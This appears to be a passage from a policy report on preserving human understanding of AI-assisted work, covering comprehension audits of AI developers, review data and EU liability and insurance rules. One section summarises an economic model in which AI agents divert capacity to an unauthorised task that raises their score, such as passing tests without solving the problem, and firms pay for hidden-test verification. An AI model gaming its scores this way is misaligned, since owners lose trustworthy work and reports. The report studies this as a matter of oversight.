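People in the AI group used the assistant in different ways. Four had it do all the work, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then asked it questions about that code, and scored 86%. These groups are small, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more skilled ones may simply have asked better questions. Still, the results suggest that an institution can preserve understanding without banning AI.

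The experiment lasted about an hour and tested whether people learned something new, so it doesn't show whether experts lose what they already know, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested they do. The newsletter article *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes a second study, in which AI help reduced the odds of a correct answer about the code by 42%. The effect was statistically significant only for open questions, such as why the programmer had chosen a particular approach, so a multiple-choice test might miss much of the loss.

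### What code reviews reveal about attention

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI projects. They collected data on 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter.

The researchers separated 42 "fleet" accounts, which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They divided the other pull requests by whether they contained traces of AI use, such as an automatic signature. By the end, 17% of all submitted pull requests contained such traces. The true share of AI-assisted pull requests is higher, because many tools leave no trace.

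| Pull requests | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Traces of AI | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The fall in review rates is less clear than it looks in the table. Among projects that were active throughout the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet pull requests in June 2026. Weighting projects by their number of contributors also removes the gap between pull requests with and without traces of AI.

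The fall in comments per line is better supported, but it reflects both fewer comments and longer pull requests. The paper's monthly figures work out to about 1.45 comments on each reviewed pull request without traces of AI in early 2024, and about 1.1 in June 2026. Over the same period, the average length of these pull requests grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600. Most of the fall therefore comes from longer changes, some of which may be machine-generated files that nobody needs to read. Regular contributors submitted nearly three times as much code as before, so reviewers had much more to understand even where they commented almost as often.

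Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, and paying attention doesn't guarantee understanding. One reviewer may read a change closely and have nothing to add, while another may correct a spelling mistake without understanding what the program does. Public projects may also differ from the private work of leading developers. Bodkin and colleagues would use such figures to decide where auditors should look, and would judge understanding only by questioning people.

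### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it, and does not examine the work itself. Bodkin and colleagues designed the six-stage procedure for companies that use AI to build more AI.

During onboarding, auditors with expert technical skills learn how the company works, much as new employees would. They need access to its code, documents and training materials, which they could get as embedded evaluators or through an audit at the second assurance level. In the monitoring stage, they follow experiments, code changes and upcoming releases, and watch for warning signs such as longer code changes with fewer comments.

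The auditors then select a "contribution", a meaningful unit of work that changes the company's products or beliefs. It might be a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the company trains a model, and it could include hundreds of pull requests or AI agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much of it AI did. Auditors choose some contributions because they look risky or important and draw others at random.

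In the fourth stage, the auditors study the contribution without telling the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, so the contributors have little time to learn what they should already know. The company proposes who will attend, but the auditors can require others who played a material part to attend too.

The meeting is an oral examination of up to about 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They also have to disclose anything they learned only after finishing the work. The required depth varies by subject:

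| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, and how the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and analysis of the results |
| Limited, no more than the field as a whole understands | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

The team passes if every important aspect of the system has at least one person who can adequately answer questions about it. A team with a gap in a noncritical area can pass conditionally, with a deadline for closing the gap. A team fails if it has a single critical gap or repeatedly gives weak answers about something important.

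In one of the paper's invented examples, a team has built a program that ranks versions of a model and sends the best one to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the ranking excludes test runs that stopped early. When the auditor asks to see where the program does this, a colleague finds that it instead gives those runs a middling score for the parts they didn't complete. Nobody knows whether it has ever sent out a version with unfinished tests, so the team fails. In a second example, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but knows exactly what she did and what remains unexplained. She passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit tests whether people understand their work rather than whether they do it well.

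The fifth stage is the response. Contributors can correct a draft of the report, and they or their managers can appeal to an audit review board. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because a new meeting would give the team more time to study. If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap in its understanding. The pause continues during an appeal. A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions until it does. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

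Finally, the auditors and the board look for trends across teams, compare how strictly different auditors grade, and revise the grading rules. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to publish regular reports with confidential details removed.

The pause distinguishes this proposal from Lin and colleagues' threshold, which calls for corrective action but has no formal process for stopping work. People might also understand their systems better simply because they expect an audit. In an experiment Mosier and colleagues reported in 1996, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

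### How many audits are enough

An auditor can examine only a small share of a developer's work, so the number of audits matters. Let f be the failure rate, the share of contributions whose teams would fail. A random audit finds no failure with probability 1 − f, and n independent audits all find none with probability (1 − f)^n. To have a chance d of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

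1 − (1 − f)^n ≥ d, or equivalently n ≥ ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f).

If a quarter of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of detection, n is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or just over 16. They therefore need 17 audits. Rarer failures take many more:

| Failure rate (f) | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
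| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A programme of 17 audits has only a 58% chance of finding at least one failure when the failure rate is 5%. It can detect a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss a single team that doesn't understand a safety filter. Auditors would have to find such a team by following warning signs.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they may cluster, because a team that has lost track of one project has probably lost track of others. Suppose auditors examine two contributions from each of eight teams, and each team either passes both or fails both. The 16 audits are then only as informative as eight, and the chance of finding a failure when f is 25% falls from 99% to 90%. Auditors can reduce this problem by spreading their audits over more teams.

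The formula also assumes that an audit never passes a team that should fail. If auditors recognised only 70% of such teams, they would need 24 audits instead of 17. Finding one failure in 17 audits would also give only a rough idea of how common failures are, because that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 29%.

### Staff time, and the lack of a trial

Nobody had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026, and there appears to be no published trial since. They suggest a pilot at a leading developer with 22 audits over three months and no binding pauses. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. Scaling these figures in proportion gives a rough estimate for a regular programme:

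| Estimate for one quarter | 17 audits | 90 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' time | 770 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Company staff's time | 120 hours | 610 hours |
| Full-time auditors | 2 | 8 or 9 |
| Cost at an assumed $200 an hour | $180,000 | $940,000 |

The estimate leaves out the company's work in training the auditors and giving them access. It also leaves out delayed releases, which could cost a leading developer far more than the audits.

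In the pilot, two auditors would grade each meeting separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Even perfect agreement would not show that they had measured understanding. If they found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the test might be too easy. The auditors could check by also testing a few volunteers who had only a day to study someone else's contribution. If the volunteers passed, the test would be too easy.

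### Examinations for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries have tested people's understanding for decades. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear reactor operators, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies pilots.

| | Reactor operators | Private pilots | Comprehension audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner tests | Reactor theory, plant systems and procedures in writing; handling of faults in a simulator | Written knowledge, then an oral examination and a flight | A team's understanding of one recent piece of work |
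| Later checks | An operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years | A review with an instructor every two years | Random or risk-based selection |
| Main costs | A realistic simulator, instructors and time away from work | At least two hours with an instructor, plus the aircraft | About 45 auditor hours per audit |

These systems show that a regulator can make a person's right to work depend on repeated tests. An operator has to respond to a simulated fault, not only describe the right response. In a comprehension audit, the auditors could similarly insert an error into a copy of a team's program and ask the team to diagnose it.

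The comparison has limits. A reactor works on well-understood principles and changes slowly, so examiners can reuse questions with known answers. AI auditors have to work out the right answers for each new contribution, which is why preparation takes far longer than the meeting.

The example office's software is closer to a reactor in this respect, because benefit law is public and changes rarely. An examiner could ask the manager what last month's update changed for claimants with two employers. If each audit took 20 hours of staff time at $60 an hour, quarterly audits would cost $4,800 a year.

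### Objections

The audits expect no more knowledge of a model's internal workings than the field has, because nobody fully understands neural networks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every leading AI company now has a team that works on figuring out what its own AI is doing. An audited team can still explain which data it used, what it changed and how it tested the result. This standard avoids unfairly demanding the impossible, but a team could pass while its model was dangerous for reasons that nobody understands.

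Contributors might also cram for the meeting or secretly use AI. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder but don't rule it out. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did so in the second, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem only by switching recruitment platforms and recording screens. Zhu and colleagues warn that rehearsed answers may pass for understanding in an assessment. Cramming does less harm than cheating with AI, because a team that studies its own program before the meeting at least understands it afterwards. But the audit would then overstate how well people understood the work when they approved it.

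Companies may also use the audits to find scapegoats. If managers demand more output than anyone can read, a failed audit may look like the programmers' fault. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want the team to share responsibility, an executive to be responsible for fixing the problem after a failure, and the company to keep the results out of discipline and performance reviews. The last rule would be hard to enforce, because managers receive the reports and can remember who struggled to answer. Lin and colleagues hold that responsibility should match a person's ability to check and intervene, which suggests that auditors should also examine workloads. A team that had two days to approve 50,000 lines of code needs more time as well as more study.

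Competition gives companies a strong reason to weaken the test. A failure that delays a major release by a month could let a rival get ahead, so managers may press auditors to record the failure as a conditional pass. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but those promises don't include tests of understanding. Outside auditors whom the company can't choose would help, and a law that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage.

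Auditing ten developers under such a law would take about 15 full-time auditors at 17 audits per company each quarter, which seems feasible despite the shortage of specialists. At 90 audits per company, it would take about 80, many of whom would have to leave other safety work. The larger programme is therefore unrealistic for now, unless auditors can prepare much faster.

The hardest objection to answer is that AI could review the work better than people. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer that checked every figure caught every planted error, and the software company that came to rely on AI review saw no sudden drop in quality. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate for AI development, and that people should have to understand the work until a developer makes a strong, evidence-based case that it is safe without that understanding. They want the burden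 of proof on the developer because a hidden flaw could pass into later models and be difficult or impossible to find.

This reply is convincing where mistakes could be severe and hard to detect, but weaker for routine work whose results people can check directly. A benefits office that has measured its error rate on random cases, for example, may reasonably let AI review some of the code that formats its letters. Zhu and colleagues add that people also need to understand a system to decide what they want from it and which trade-offs they accept. An AI reviewer might confirm that a benefits program follows its instructions, but officials would still need to understand those instructions to decide whether they were fair.

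## Liability and insurance for unchecked errors

The example office would save $3 million a year by dropping its case reviews, but the people it wrongly refused would bear the losses. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, shifts some of those losses to the organisation that could have prevented them. An office that must compensate each wrongly refused claimant loses money on every error it misses, so it has a reason to fund checks even if no regulator requires them.

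### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the law required. Suppose a private firm runs the example office under contract, and each wrong decision costs a claimant $20,000. The firm can check no decisions, the 10% in which the AI is least confident, or all of them. A court that weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents would expect the firm to check every decision.

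| What the firm checks | Cost of checks | Errors left | Claimants' losses | Firm's total cost under strict liability | Firm's total cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2,000 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Least confident 10% | $0.3 million | 1,160 | $23.2 million | $23.5 million | $23.5 million |
| Everything | $3 million | 600 | $12 million | $15 million | $3 million |

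The firm checks everything under either rule, but under negligence claimants bear the remaining $12 million because the firm was careful enough. Strict liability also rewards improvements that a court would not think to demand, such as a better way of reading pay slips. Negligence requires the court to decide how much checking is enough, and few offices have measured their catch rates well enough to inform that decision.

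The table assumes that every wronged claimant wins compensation. Many never discover the error or can't prove it. If v is the share who prove their case, the firm's cost under strict liability is the cost of checks plus v times the claimants' losses. The firm then spends the following on checks:

| Share who prove their case (v) | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
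| 100% | $3 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $300,000 | $3 million |
| 8% | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| 1% | Nothing | Nothing |

In the earlier appeals example, 8% of wronged claimants won. Negligence works better at 20% because a firm that completes the full check escapes all liability. That advantage disappears if courts award damages only for errors that the missing checks would have caught. Negligence also requires claimants to show that the firm was careless as well as wrong, so v would probably be lower.

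If a court knew that only one victim in five would ever be paid, it could multiply each award by five, but courts rarely know that share. Making errors easier to prove is more practical. It also discourages poor record-keeping, which otherwise saves the firm money by reducing the share of victims who are paid.

An article on FindLaw argues that sellers add liability costs to their prices, so consumers pay for the protection they receive and should prefer efficient rules. A benefits claimant, however, is not the firm's customer, so taxpayers would pay the firm's higher fee for protection that claimants receive.

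### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, known as the new Product Liability Directive, holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and makes defects easier to prove. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Software counts as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

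Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of harm:

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless someone uses the data for work |
| Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | Not by itself |

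The last row comes from the directive's preamble and excludes most of the AI decisions discussed so far. A patient could claim if screening software missed a tumour that then spread. If an office wrongly refused a woman's benefit, however, she could not claim the lost money. A borrower or job applicant whom software wrongly rejected could not claim either. The directive also excludes services as such, so a deployer is not normally liable under the directive unless it developed the system for its own use or substantially modified it.

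If the patient sues the developer, she first has to give the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as an expert's opinion that the tumour was visible on the original image. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for that version of the software, and can require the developer to present it in an understandable form. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets.

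The court presumes that the software was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The developer can try to disprove each presumption.

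A missed tumour does not prove a defect, because the test is whether the software was as safe as the public is entitled to expect. But a third party's contribution, such as a radiologist's failure to notice the mistake, does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although national law may let the developer recover part of the money from that third party. According to the preamble, manufacturers must also anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse, including mistakes by machine operators who lose concentration. A developer who knows that reviewers stop paying attention when errors are rare would therefore struggle to defend a design that depended on constant attention.

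Developers can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove this defence for some products. They can't argue that a defect arose after release if it came from software or updates under their control.

The patient has three years to sue after she learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for a minimum of only six months, so the most useful evidence may be gone by the time she sues. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and the directive does not specify what happens if a developer lawfully deleted its logs.

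Disclosure will also cost money. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* describes it as long established, onerous and expensive in England and Ireland, while many EU countries have had very limited rules on it. In the United States, lawyers still debate whether AI is a product. An article on Lawfare argues that courts should treat it as one because it can cause harm on a massive scale.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

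The European Commission proposed a second law that would have helped some of the people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, the September 2022 proposal would have let national courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing harm, and would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives the example of job applicants, who would have found it easier to sue if an AI had discriminated against them.

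In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI liability proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Some lawmakers and member states resisted (Kroet, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

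The European Parliament's internal market committee had called the proposed AI Liability Directive premature and unnecessary. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that it would have led to different rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that some in the industry hoped the withdrawal would simplify a patchwork of regulation, while critics called it a "strategic mistake".

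Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposed AI Liability Directive, rejected the idea that the AI Act made the directive redundant, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The law firm Wiggin quotes his complaint that the Commission had chosen "a Wild West approach". A 2024 study for the Parliament had recommended a broader regulation on software liability, partly to prevent fragmentation.

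Virkkunen's argument is stronger against a directive than against common rules in general, because each country writes its own law to carry out a directive, while a regulation applies directly across the EU. Withdrawing the proposal also leaves differing national rules in place. The claim that the proposal was unnecessary is least convincing for decisions about benefits, loans and jobs, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover financial loss or discrimination. People can still sue under national law or seek compensation for breaches of the GDPR, but without the help in proving their case that the proposal would have given them.

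### Blaming the nearest person

A liability rule also has to determine who pays. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over the system. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. Elish studied public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, but she argues that these perceptions can influence official investigations and the law.

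One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, so the reactor partly melted. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters. News coverage still focused on human error.

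In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misidentified her, and the car's factory-installed automatic braking was off while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver who was supposed to take over in an emergency may have been looking at her phone. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

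Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen the malfunction. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often operators take the blame unfairly.

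The example office's reviewers would be in a similar position if the law made them pay personally for errors they missed. Each of the 30 reviewers misses about 20 errors a year. If one in ten of these led to a $20,000 claim, each reviewer would owe $40,000 a year. They can't reduce their caseload or fix the AI, so they might leave or demand much higher pay. They might also approve every doubtful application, since overpaid claimants don't sue.

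| Who pays | What they can change | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Attention and individual decisions | Approve doubtful claims, pass cases on or leave |
| Deployer | Staffing, number of checks and choice of system | Fund checks that cost less than the compensation they save |
| Developer | The model, its tests and its updates | Fix faults for all customers, restrict risky uses or add warnings |

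Making deployers liable is the best way to get them to provide enough reviewers, while making developers liable is better for faults that affect many customers, such as software that misreads pay slips. A sensible combination would let claimants recover everything from the deployer, without having to work out which company was responsible. The deployer could then reclaim from the developer the share of the loss caused by a software fault. But a small deployer may have to accept a contract that excludes the developer's liability, and would then pay for faults it can't fix.

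### When firms buy too little verification

Liability works poorly when nobody can trace a loss to one firm. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how much firms spend on checking AI agents whose behaviour creates a shared risk. In the model, many small, identical firms give agents control of some computing capacity. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its score without helping the owner, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the unauthorised task less attractive.

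As agents divert more capacity across the whole economy, a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely. Each firm treats wages and the probability of this loss as fixed, because its own influence on them is tiny.

In this model, firms buy too much verification if there is no shared risk. Each firm expects verification to make its AI more useful at current wages. But when every firm verifies more, they all want more workers, and because the supply of workers is fixed, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This partly cancels the reduction in diversion that each firm paid for, and people would be better off if all firms together verified slightly less.

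Shared risk adds two benefits that individual firms ignore. More verification makes the common loss less likely, and the lower risk gives agents a stronger incentive to do useful work. For a small increase in verification by all firms, starting from the amount they choose themselves, the effect on welfare is

wage effect + incentive effect + direct risk effect.

The first term is negative and the other two are positive, so firms buy too little verification only if the other two together outweigh the first. Applying Pinter's formulas to the paper's numerical example gives about −0.006, +0.002 and +0.022 per unit of verification, so firms buy too little in that example. If the common loss were only about a quarter as sensitive to diversion and nothing else changed, the three terms would roughly cancel out.

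A small shift of spending from AI capacity to verification improves welfare whenever shared risk exists, provided that agents divert some capacity and the feedback from risk is not too strong. Firms have slightly less AI, but more of it does useful work. This supports asking firms to spend a larger share of their AI budgets on checking, but it does not show that a subsidy for verification would have the same effect, because firms might change their AI capacity in a different way.

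The model has no liability rule, and the parameters in the example are illustrative. The model also leaves out people, such as benefits claimants, who are harmed by a firm's errors but neither own the firm nor work for it. If nobody compensates them, firms have another reason to check too little. The result about excessive verification is therefore a poor argument against checking decisions about claimants.

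### What insurance could require

Suppose the firm that runs the example office insures itself against claims under strict liability, and 8% of wronged claimants prove their case. An insurer that adds 25% to expected compensation for its costs and profit would charge the following premiums:

| What the firm checks | Expected compensation | Premium | Premium plus checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.2 million | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
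| Least confident 10% | $1.86 million | $2.32 million | $2.62 million |
| Everything | $0.96 million | $1.2 million | $4.2 million |

The firm would check the least confident 10%, as it would without insurance. Accurate premiums preserve the incentives that liability creates, but they can't make up for claims that victims never bring. If the insurer charged every firm the same premium regardless of its checks, the firm would save $300,000 by dropping them.

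An insurer can also make checks a condition of the policy. For example, it could require random reviews of confident decisions, a minimum rate at which reviewers catch planted errors, and notice before the firm changes models. Unlike a single insured firm, the insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which checks reduce them. But if it refuses to pay because the firm broke a condition, the claimant may get nothing. A better contract would require the insurer to pay the claimant and let it recover the money from the firm.

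So far, insurers seem more interested in excluding AI losses than in controlling them. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers expressly cover AI, but exclusions are more common. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a Verisk business that writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One of them, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. The definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I". A language model that reads pay slips would probably meet that definition.

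Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that insurers can choose whether to use the ISO exclusion and that cyber or property policies may still cover some AI losses. It also describes an exclusion from the insurer Berkley with "Absolute" in its title. In July, a lawyer quoted by Carrier Management (2026) said insurers were increasingly filing with state regulators to use three of the ISO forms. These filings show what insurers want to be able to exclude, but they don't show how many policies contain the exclusions.

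The ISO exclusion would matter to a company whose AI injured someone. Errors by a firm that runs a benefits office mostly cause financial losses, so the firm would usually look to professional liability insurance instead. If that policy excluded all AI losses, the firm would still have a reason to check its decisions, because it would pay for errors itself. But claimants could recover no more than the firm could afford, and the insurer would have no reason to inspect how the firm checks its decisions.

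Fenwick compares this with the history of cyber insurance. At first, ordinary policies neither mentioned nor clearly excluded cyber losses. Insurers then added exclusions and eventually sold separate cyber policies. AI insurance may develop the same way, but insurers need claims data to set prices, and there appears to be no public dataset linking AI losses to the checks a company carried out.

Collecting such data will take time. Suppose each deployer has a 5% chance of a large claim in any year. An insurer that followed ten deployers for three years would have a 21% chance of seeing no claims at all, and could easily conclude that the risk was much smaller. Deployers that use the same model may also suffer losses at the same time, so insuring more of them spreads the risk less than insuring more houses against fire does.

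The Product Liability Directive may provide some information. Member states must publish final appeal judgments, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The first evaluation of the directive, due by December 2030, must cover the availability of product liability insurance. Private settlements and purely financial losses will mostly be missing.

### Where liability gives the wrong incentives

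Liability gives a firm little reason to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose an AI system has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million a year. A firm with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year. It would therefore not spend $1 million a year to eliminate the danger. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the policy's limit. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use compensation schemes, preferably not funded with public money, to pay victims when the liable company is insolvent. Such schemes encourage checking only if riskier companies contribute more.

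Small losses cause the opposite problem, because few of the 900 people underpaid by $300 would sue. Group claims can help, but regulatory fines for each error would be a more reliable incentive, since they would not depend on victims finding a lawyer.

Fear of negligence claims can also lead a firm to add signatures instead of reviewing decisions more carefully. At Cigna's reported 1.2 seconds per decision, a second signature on every decision would cost the example office about $2,000 a year. If a court accepted that signature as evidence of care, the firm would get legal protection for less than a thousandth of the cost of a real check. Courts and insurers should therefore judge a firm's review process by how many errors the reviewers catch rather than by the number of signatures.

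A firm that discovers its reviewers catch only 20% of errors has produced evidence against itself, so its lawyers may advise against measuring at all. This matters less under strict liability, because the firm pays for proven errors anyway and saves money by finding them. Under a negligence rule, a court could treat the failure to measure as careless.

As with approval before use, fixed costs fall hardest on small organisations. Legal advice and insurance at $50,000 a year would add 50 cents per decision at the example office but $50 at an office making 1,000 decisions a year. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company, but injured people can still sue the small company directly. The directive includes partner and linked companies when measuring a company's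 size, so a large group cannot benefit from this rule by putting its riskiest software in a small subsidiary.
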